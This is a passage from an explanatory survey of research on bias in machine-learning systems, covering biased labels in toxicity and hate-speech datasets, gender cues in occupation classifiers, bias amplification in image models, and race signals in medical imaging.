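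Lenders and Calders (2022) collected biased labels from people for *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. They took an existing dataset on students' study habits, free time and exam grades, and asked participants to predict the grades from limited information about each student. Lenders and Calders expected bias against boys, because of stereotypes that boys are lazy or immature, and a preliminary study confirmed it. The resulting dataset has both a real exam result and a biased human judgement for every student, so researchers can train a model on the judgements and test it against the real results.

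This avoids the selective-labels problem, since every student had a chance to take the exam. The errors also come from human stereotypes instead of a formula, so they can vary within a group. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) examines which subgroups of students these errors affected.

But researchers have less control over the bias in this dataset than over a planted one, because they can't set its size in advance. Participants also knew little about each student, so some of their mistakes reflect missing information instead of prejudice. They were making predictions in an experiment, which had no effect on anyone's education. The comparison also assumes that the exam was fair to boys and girls.

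## Text classifiers trained on comments and biographies

A text classifier can treat groups unequally for at least three reasons, which are hard to tell apart from its output. The training data may contain mostly abusive uses of a word such as "gay". Annotators may have judged one dialect more harshly than another. Or the labels may be accurate and reflect a real imbalance, such as the small share of surgeons who are women. In each case, a word or a way of writing predicts the label, so a classifier that fits the labels well will use it. But a remedy for one cause may do little about the others.

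### Identity terms in toxic comments

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, develops software that scores how toxic a comment is. Its early classifiers gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

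Some identity terms were much more common in the toxic comments than in the data as a whole. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Approximate share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
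| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

These labels could all be correct, since many people use "gay" as an insult. The classifier was a convolutional network, which can use context. But the data contained only about 270 harmless comments with the word "gay", too few for the network to learn to distinguish them from insults.

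Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so differences in error rates between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

The team then added 4,620 almost all harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. For each term, they added enough to bring the share of toxic examples among texts containing it down to the overall share. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other networks with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

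For each term, they calculated how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up these differences. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the selected passages but rose to 77.7 with the random ones. Because the random passages did not lower the total, the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms and not just from more text. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. However, more than two thirds of the variation between terms remained.

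The experiment does not show how the association got into the data. A follow-up paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), lists three possible sources: the people who use the site, the raters' prejudices, and how researchers choose which comments to label. Adding harmless examples lowers the average label for comments containing "gay", whichever source is responsible.

### Dialect and offensive-language labels

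Tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them, provide more direct evidence about annotators' judgements. Some everyday greetings in AAE contain words that are offensive when outsiders use them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing detector, trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognize words typical of areas with different racial compositions.

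In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In another collection, of about 100,000 tweets, this probability had a correlation of 0.35 with the label "abusive". The correlations with hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the first collection and 0.14 in the second.

Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each collection and compared its errors on African American English (AAE) with those on "white-aligned" English, the dialect detector's category for language typical of white areas.

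| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | other tweets classified as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | hateful or offensive tweets classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | other tweets classified as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | hateful, abusive or spam tweets classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

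Overall accuracy did not reveal this pattern. The network trained on the smaller collection was 94.3% accurate on AAE and 87.5% on white-aligned English. The false positive rates may also be too low, because calculating them assumes that the crowdworkers' labels are correct.

To test whether annotators contributed to the correlation, the team asked new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share was 33.1% among workers shown the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race. The workers asked to consider race were also less likely to personally find the tweets offensive.

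The tweets were the same in all three groups, so the added information changed the labels. This is good evidence that part of the link between dialect and label comes from annotators' judgements, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of them were white. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's background can sometimes reinforce their biases.

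*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined how annotators' toxicity ratings vary with their identities and beliefs. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ratings of anti-Black language by Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, were closer to those of high scorers than to those of low scorers. The choice of annotators can therefore affect whose speech a classifier flags and whom it protects.

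### Biased samples and biased judgements

A correlation between dialect and label can also come from how researchers collect tweets. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 tweets in African American English, 600 of them labeled "offensive". A keyword search may have found 600 offensive tweets, or it may have found 300 and annotators mislabeled another 300 harmless ones. A classifier learns the same average rate of offensive labels either way. Adding harmless tweets would correct for a skewed search, but biased annotators might mislabel some of the new tweets too.

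Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found evidence that sampling matters. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and applied them to 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote black-aligned language and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote white-aligned language. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the variant of the n-word ending in "a". The table shows the share of tweets that classifiers trained on four of the datasets put in each category.

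| Who labeled the training data | Category | All tweets, black-aligned / white-aligned | Tweets with the keyword, black-aligned / white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (25,000 tweets) | offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% |
| Crowdworkers (25,000 tweets) | hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% |
| Crowdworkers (92,000 tweets) | abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% |
| Researchers (20,000 tweets) | harassment | 3.2% / 2.3% | 8.5% / 7.8% |
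| Activists (7,000 tweets) | sexism | 2.3% / 1.2% | 4.0% / 2.6% |

The keyword was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. When every tweet contained it, the differences mostly shrank, and for hate speech the difference reversed. A few words therefore account for much of the disparity. Researchers had built several of the datasets by searching for possible hate terms, some of which are common in AAE. The searches brought in many AAE tweets, often with words that annotators label offensive. As *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out, a model could learn to associate AAE with offensive language even if every annotation were perfect.

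The classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, recruited for their relevant expertise, still predicted sexism in black-aligned tweets almost twice as often as in white-aligned ones.

### Disputes over detecting dialect

Both studies depend on a detector that estimates dialect from words. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may also associate some of these words with abuse. If a swear word raises both the estimated probability of AAE and the chance of an "offensive" label, it creates a correlation between the two even if annotators ignore everything else about the dialect.

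A detector also simplifies what it measures. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion classifiers, covers only Los Angeles because African American English has many regional and social varieties. Not all African Americans use the dialect, and some of its speakers are not African American.

Sap and colleagues partly avoided these problems by also testing their classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by African American users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. The gap is smaller than the one between estimated dialects (38.7% against 18.5%), but the dialect detector can't have caused it.

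Neither comparison proves that the classifier is wrong, because nobody labeled these tweets for offensiveness. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, but say that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues expect white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, because such language often targets African Americans. If they are right, even equal rates of predicted hate speech would be unfair to black users.

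### Predicting occupations from biographies

Accurate and representative labels can still lead a classifier to treat men and women differently. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and inferred gender from the pronouns. They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography.

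The classifiers were worse at recognising members of whichever sex was under-represented in an occupation. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier based only on which words appeared in a biography identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the gap in true positive rate (women's minus men's) was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three types of classifier tested.

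Bayes' rule shows why this happens. Suppose the rest of a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and that half of physicians are women. The pronoun "she" multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by 0.146/0.5, or 0.29, which gives a probability of 23%. The pronoun "he" multiplies them by 0.854/0.5, or 1.71, which gives 63%. These probabilities are correct on average, but a classifier that picks the more likely occupation calls every such man a surgeon and every such woman a physician.

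De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the effect of gender words by removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she". This changed the prediction for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. A classifier that had labeled some female surgeons as professors or physicians correctly labeled them as surgeons when their biographies used male words.

Such errors can compound an imbalance. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons the classifier identified, 11.6% would be women. If those people became the next pool of candidates and the error rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 9%. In the team's own simulations, the gap in true positive rates widened as women became rarer.

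### What remains after removing gender words

The team next deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps in true positive rate shrank, but some remained large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining text contained information about gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a neural network predicted a person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most useful for this prediction. The occupation classifier also gave more weight to "women" after the researchers had removed the explicit gender words, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for them.

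Some of the association seems to have come from outside the biographies. When the researchers put "she" back into the test biographies, the neural network gave it considerable weight, even though the word did not appear in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the network's word embeddings, which came from other web text and already linked "she" to related words.

Some of the remaining gap may come from factors other than gender itself. For example, male and female surgeons may have different specialties or describe similar work differently. Deleting every word correlated with gender would also remove much of the evidence about a person's job, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such deletion infeasible.

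### Can balancing the data remove the correlation?

If a skewed dataset causes the bias, one remedy is to balance the data. Dixon and colleagues did this by adding text. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), Zhang, Bai and colleagues instead reweighted the existing examples, which requires only a list of identity terms. They treat the problem as selection bias and report that their method reduces the bias without much loss of performance on new data.

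In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can memorise the pairs, and may then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If pairs were balanced too, longer combinations could still mislead the model, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

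They also argue that models need some of these correlations. People rarely state all the relevant context, so a reader has to make default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy.

The argument is strongest against attempts to remove all such correlations. A developer who only wants to stop "gay" from predicting toxicity can keep the link between "idiot" and toxicity. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations, which is consistent with the partial improvement Dixon and colleagues found. But "surgeons are usually men" is a useful default in the same sense as "people like gifts", so a person still has to decide that a recruiting system should not use it.

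Balancing the training data works best when the bias comes from a skewed sample. If annotators misjudged individual tweets, matching the label shares across dialects does not correct their labels. For biographies, using equal numbers of men and women in each occupation would stop gender from predicting occupation, but it would not remove differences in how male and female surgeons describe their work. The training data would also no longer reflect the real workforce.

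### Tests of newer moderation systems

Identity terms still affected the scores given by commercial moderation services in 2024. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five services more than five million queries between March and August of that year. In one test, they replaced minority terms in the templates from Dixon's study with terms for the corresponding majority. Most minority terms raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for some groups, and scores for Latinx people were often lower than for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

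The same services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful sentences in a dataset designed to contain few slurs or other obvious signals, as would be expected if they relied on particular words. The test cannot establish the cause because the companies don't publish their training data, but Hartmann and colleagues suspect that most sentences containing "gay" in that data are labeled as hate. Public data does have this skew. In HateXplain, a widely used research dataset, 85% of the sentences with the neutral identity terms they tested had a hate label.

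*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) also found that five moderation systems, four of them intended for generative AI, wrongly flagged speech about identity more often than other speech. The systems were more likely to flag content about disability as related to self-harm or health, and content about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

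Systems based on large language models can make different mistakes. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the same sentence could receive very different scores from different systems. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems put more weight on the overall sentiment.

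Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, remain especially difficult for classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts that annotators from the relevant communities had judged. Agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero. WildGuard, designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

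Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helped some systems but not others. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved the most, but mainly because it became more lenient. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it was also more likely to miss abuse.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing context. The human annotators had been told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. In *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o's judgements of reclaimed slurs varied with the author's race, much as human annotators' did. Telling crowdworkers about race had a similar effect in 2019. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared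 models with 1,854 people and found that larger models came close to human judgements, but demographic and lexical biases remained pervasive.

Most of the named models in these tests date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026. Sabadin and colleagues offer some evidence on how performance changes as systems improve. They tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, on telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but remained near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

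## Image models that amplify gender associations or use patient race

Image classifiers can link gender to an activity or object more strongly than their training data do, which is called bias amplification. The labels in most of these studies record something visible in a photograph, such as an oven or a person cooking, so annotators' prejudice is a less likely source of bias than it is when they label tweets as offensive. The amplification comes mainly from how the model learns and how its scores are turned into decisions. In medical imaging, models can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, but it is much harder to show that they use race to make a diagnosis.

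### Measuring bias amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained models on two collections of photographs, imSitu and COCO. imSitu's labels give the activity in each picture and who is doing it. The researchers kept 212 activities that people perform, with about 60,000 pictures. COCO's labels list the objects in each picture. The researchers took gender from captions that mentioned a man or a woman, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people. Their models predicted gender together with the activity or objects.

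For each activity or object o, they calculated the share of its pictures that show each gender g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

where c counts the pictures with both. They identified the gender with more than half of the training pictures, then subtracted its share in the training data from its share in the model's predictions. The average of these differences over all activities or objects is the mean bias amplification.

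In the imSitu training data, 67% of the people cooking were women and 33% were men. In the model's predictions, 84% were women and 16% were men. The paper's abstract reports this change as a disparity that grew from 33% to 68%, which is roughly the women's share minus the men's.

Such an increase can occur even if the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in half of the pictures and impossible to tell in the rest, and 67% of the cooks in each half are women. A model that always chooses the more likely answer labels the obvious cases correctly and calls everyone else a woman, so it predicts women in 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100%, or 83.5%, of the pictures. The exaggeration comes from turning a probability of 67% into a definite answer.

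Men made up 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data but 12% in the model's predictions on the development images. Their share of people tuning an instrument or machine rose from 88% to 100%. Amplification was greater where the training data were more skewed, averaging 7.2 percentage points for activities with at least 70% of one gender, compared with 5.0 points for all activities. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

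Zhao and colleagues then added constraints that applied to all the test pictures together. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusted the scores of pairings such as "woman" and "cooking" to try to bring the predicted gender shares for each activity or object within 5 percentage points of those in the training data. The table gives results on the test sets.

| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
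| Mean amplification, original model | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Mean amplification, with constraints | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Activities or objects outside the 5-point limit | 149 before, 102 after | 38 before, 16 after |
| Recognition performance | 24.1% before, 24.0% after | 45.4% before, 45.4% after |

The constraints removed 40% to 48% of the amplification with almost no loss of performance, so the amplification they removed did little to help the models recognise pictures. The predicted share of men in cooking pictures rose only from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the training data.

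### Which way does the bias run?

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure can give misleading results, partly because it ignores how common each gender is in the whole dataset. Men make up 71% of the COCO dataset but appear in only 56% of its pictures with ovens, so they are under-represented in those pictures. Zhao's measure still treats ovens as associated with men, because men appear in more than half of them. The model reduced men's share by a further 10 points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

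The measured amplification can also depend on which group the errors affect. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in a dataset have some label. If a model misses the label for those 10 women, the amplification is 20 points. If it wrongly gives the label to the 10 men without it, the amplification is only about 3 points, although both models make ten errors that strengthen the same association.

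The measure also does not show whether a person's gender affected the predicted object or the object affected the predicted gender. Men's share of pictures with keyboards was 70% in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, although 0.32% contained one, so the increase did not come from predicting keyboards too often for men. It came from errors in the predicted gender, since the model identified 78% of the people pictured with keyboards as men.

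A badly placed cut-off explains most of the COCO result. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, but only 71.2% showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the model predicted "man" for the right share of pictures, Zhao's measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, a much larger reduction than the constraints had achieved.

Their own measure separates the two directions. To find out how gender affects a predicted label, it compares the following for each group a:

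Δ = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a)

Here T is the recorded label, such as "painting", and T̂ is the prediction. If the label is less common in the group than in the whole dataset, the sign of Δ is reversed, so that a positive number always means a stronger association. The measure is the average of these values over all groups and labels. With A and T swapped, the formula measures the effect of an object or activity on predicted gender.

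Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a dataset are painting, and a model predicts painting for 85% of the women and 20% of the men. The model's rate is 10 points too high for women and 5 points too low for men, so the amplification is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points. With two groups and one label, the amplification is always half the difference between the gap in predictions (here 65 points) and the gap in labels (50 points).

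Wang and Russakovsky tested their measure by training models on COCO pictures with the people visible or completely masked.

| Measure | People visible | People masked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's measure | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Effect of gender on predicted objects | 0.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Effect of objects on predicted gender | 2.7 points | 4.9 points |

Without a visible person, the model could predict gender only from the surrounding objects, so the effect of objects on predicted gender grew. The effect of gender on predicted objects was close to zero even with people visible, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Not predicting gender at all would therefore be the safest way to avoid most of the amplification here.

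Neither measure shows whether the associations in the training data are acceptable. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS risk scores, even though the false positive rates differed greatly between racial groups. The choice of reference data can also determine the result. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in missing words. They found clear amplification of the link between gender and occupation when they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common, but none when they compared the same outputs with US employment statistics.

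Researchers continue to revise these measures. *DPA* (2024) points out that when the dataset is balanced, earlier measures cannot distinguish an increase in bias in a given direction from a decrease, and proposes one that can. Bias is harder to measure in captions because the same scene can be described in many ways. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one existing caption measure's results depend on which model converts the sentences into numbers, and proposes a directional alternative.

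### What makes a model amplify bias?

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, investigated the causes of amplification in an artificial setting where they controlled the bias. They took collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects, and randomly divided the types of object into a positive and a negative class. They then created two groups by inverting the colours of some pictures, as in a photographic negative, and leaving the rest unchanged.

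Hall and colleagues inverted a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. If ε is 0, inversion is unrelated to the class. If ε is 0.3, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, so a model that uses only inversion is right 80% of the time. The test pictures had the same bias. They measured the effect of the group on the predicted class with Wang and Russakovsky's metric.

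The models did not amplify bias when the training data had none. At intermediate levels of bias, they consistently amplified it, usually by more as the bias grew. Amplification disappeared at ε = 0.5, where the group fully determines the class and the association cannot become any stronger. On one dataset, amplification was slightly negative at ε = 0.5, probably because the networks could not always tell whether a picture was inverted.

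The smallest and largest networks amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it cannot learn the more complex shapes that distinguish the classes. A large network can learn both, but may use inversion to increase its confidence in its predictions. Regularisation, which limits the size of a network's weights, produced a similar pattern. Amplification was lowest at a stronger setting than the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who considers only accuracy may choose a model with more bias than necessary.

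Amplification also changed during training. With ε = 0.3, it was strongest near the beginning, when the network classified pictures well if their group matched the usual pattern but poorly if it didn't. It then declined as the network learned more about the objects, and rose slightly near the end.

To test whether this happened because inversion was easy to recognise, the team swapped the two tasks, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not and the type of object defined the group. Early in training, the network's predictions were now less biased than the data. In another experiment, each picture was a blend of two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. The models reduced the bias when the group's photograph was faint, and began to amplify it as that photograph became more visible than the other.

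These results are consistent with the theory that networks learn strong, simple cues first. They also suggest that the effect of a given amount of bias in the data can depend on how easily a model recognises the group. However, the groups were artificial, and inverting a picture's colours changes it much more uniformly than a person's gender does.

More data reduced amplification once the training set was large enough, but very small training sets also produced little amplification, perhaps because the networks failed to learn the bias at all. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) reaches a partly different conclusion about training time. In its simplified models, bias is neither amplified nor reduced early in training. Longer training then increases amplification in models with many parameters relative to the data, and reduces bias in smaller models. The paper uses a different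 measure from Hall's, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that no single rule about model size or training time holds for every model.

### Why balancing gender may not be enough

If men and women appear equally often with every label, gender no longer predicts any single label. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing the data this way stops models from learning gender associations. Their models predicted objects or activities, not gender.

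The researchers measured bias by how well a separate network, which they called an attacker, could guess the gender of the person in a picture. It guessed first from the correct labels and then from the classifier's output. Because classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as accurate as the classifier. Amplification is how much better the attacker did with the classifier's output than with these degraded labels. The attacker's data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

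| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses from the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Correct guesses from labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Correct guesses from the classifier's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |

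Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but much less from the classifiers' output, so amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers used features that nobody had labeled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking and appear with women more often than with men. Even if half of the cooks in the training data are women, a model may associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women.

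Tests on edited pictures support this explanation. Blacking out faces in the COCO pictures reduced amplification only from 9.9 to 9.3 points. Blacking out a box around each person reduced it to 5.3, so the surroundings still revealed something about gender. Zhao's constraints did not reduce amplification by this measure. They adjust the predicted gender shares for each object but do not remove the visual features that reveal gender.

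The comparison may overstate the amplification. The attacker received the labels as yes-or-no values but the classifier's predictions as numerical scores, which contain more detail. A score might differ slightly between men and women without changing the predicted object. The balanced COCO set was also about a quarter the size of the original, and the classifier trained on it was less accurate.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, used an image generator to balance features that have no labels. They replaced the people in COCO pictures with a generated man in one version and a generated woman in another, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Every object, background and combination of objects then appeared equally often with each gender. Because image generators also produce stereotypes, the team made 30 versions of each picture for each gender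 and kept the one for each that best preserved the original objects and colours.

The researchers measured leakage, defined as how much more accurately an attacker can guess gender from a classifier's predictions than from the true labels. For a standard network, training on the repainted pictures reduced leakage from 13.4 to 7.5, while recognition performance fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%. Removing pictures until each object was balanced by gender reduced leakage only to 12.2 and lowered performance to 58.3%. The researchers also hid the people in the test pictures and asked the models to predict their gender. The model trained on the original pictures chose one gender 6.3 times as often as the other, but the ratio was only 1.1 after training on repainted pictures. This is good evidence that much of the original association came from people's surroundings.

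Training on a mix of real and repainted pictures worked less well and taught the network a new shortcut, which was to associate traces of the image generator with women. Most of the original pictures showed men, so most of the added ones showed artificial women. To test for the shortcut, Hirota and colleagues repainted a random body part in each test picture without changing the person's gender. The ratio of predicted men to predicted women fell from 3.7 to 1.5 for the network trained on the mixture, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 for the one trained only on repainted pictures.

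### Hair colour and sex in CelebA

CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which 95% of the blond people are women, is a standard test of whether a model relies on such associations. The model must classify each person as blond or not blond. Researchers divide the test pictures into four groups by sex and hair colour, then report the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

The usual test set contains only 180 blond men but 9,767 women who are not blond (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*). A model could therefore misclassify every blond man and still have high overall accuracy.

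Researchers call the correlation between sex and blond hair in CelebA spurious because it involves a sensitive attribute and a person's sex is not part of what "blond" means. It also makes models fail on people who do not fit the pattern. But Bell and Wang consider it unlikely to do significant harm by misrepresenting a group, and a wrong guess about hair colour does not by itself deny anyone a job or medical care. CelebA is useful mainly because it records both attributes, so researchers can check whether a method reduces reliance on a known cue. A method that succeeds on CelebA may not work where the sensitive attribute is really connected to the outcome, as age is to many diseases.

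Even on this simple task, a model may not use exactly the recorded attribute as its cue. Vitry and colleagues decomposed a network's internal activity into separate patterns and looked for those that seemed to cause its mistakes. Suppressing these patterns raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 percentage points, without retraining. But none of the patterns had a correlation above 0.4 with recorded gender. Vitry and colleagues think it likely that their method failed to isolate gender as a single pattern, though the network may instead have relied on features that only partly coincide with gender.

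### Reading race from medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot identify a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks, trained on several large collections of images, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

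The team found no obvious explanation for how well the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, diagnosis and body build raised this to about 0.65, far below the networks' results. The networks could also detect race in images of patients with no recorded disease.

The signal that networks used to predict race was spread across the image, so hiding a few pixels would not remove it. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of a chest X-ray as from the whole, and they could still predict race after the researchers had filtered out so much detail that no anatomy was visible.

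Other kinds of medical data give mixed results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks could predict age and sex accurately but were much worse at predicting race, especially at other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between the groups of patients. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

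Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. Their results show that X-rays contain enough information for a network to do this, but they don't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses that information.

### Underdiagnosis and its possible causes

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested diagnostic models on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. They measured underdiagnosis, which occurs when a model wrongly classifies a sick patient as healthy. The models consistently underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, such as women and Black patients, more often than other patients, which could delay their treatment.

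In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that these results could not establish whether the models were biased. The groups might differ in characteristics such as age, in how common disease is, or in how accurately their images were labeled. Each difference can change a model's error rates and would need a different remedy.

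An invented example shows how a gap can arise even if a model ignores race and every label is correct. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 90% of patients whose X-rays show clear signs of disease are ill, as are 30% of those with faint signs. The model classifies only the patients with clear signs as ill. Half of the patients in group A have clear signs, compared with a fifth of those in group B.

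| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with clear signs | 45 | 18 |
| Ill, with faint signs | 15 | 24 |
| Share of ill patients classified as healthy | 25% | 57% |
| Share of healthy patients classified as ill | 12.5% | 3.4% |

The model gives identical X-rays the same result regardless of the patient's group, but it misses more than twice the share of ill patients in group B as in group A. The missed diagnoses would still matter to those patients, and a hospital might choose a lower cut-off to find more of them. But removing information about race from the model would not help.

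Conversely, a biased model may show no gap. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a model that had learned a bias in the labels would appear correct, as in the hiring example in the first section.

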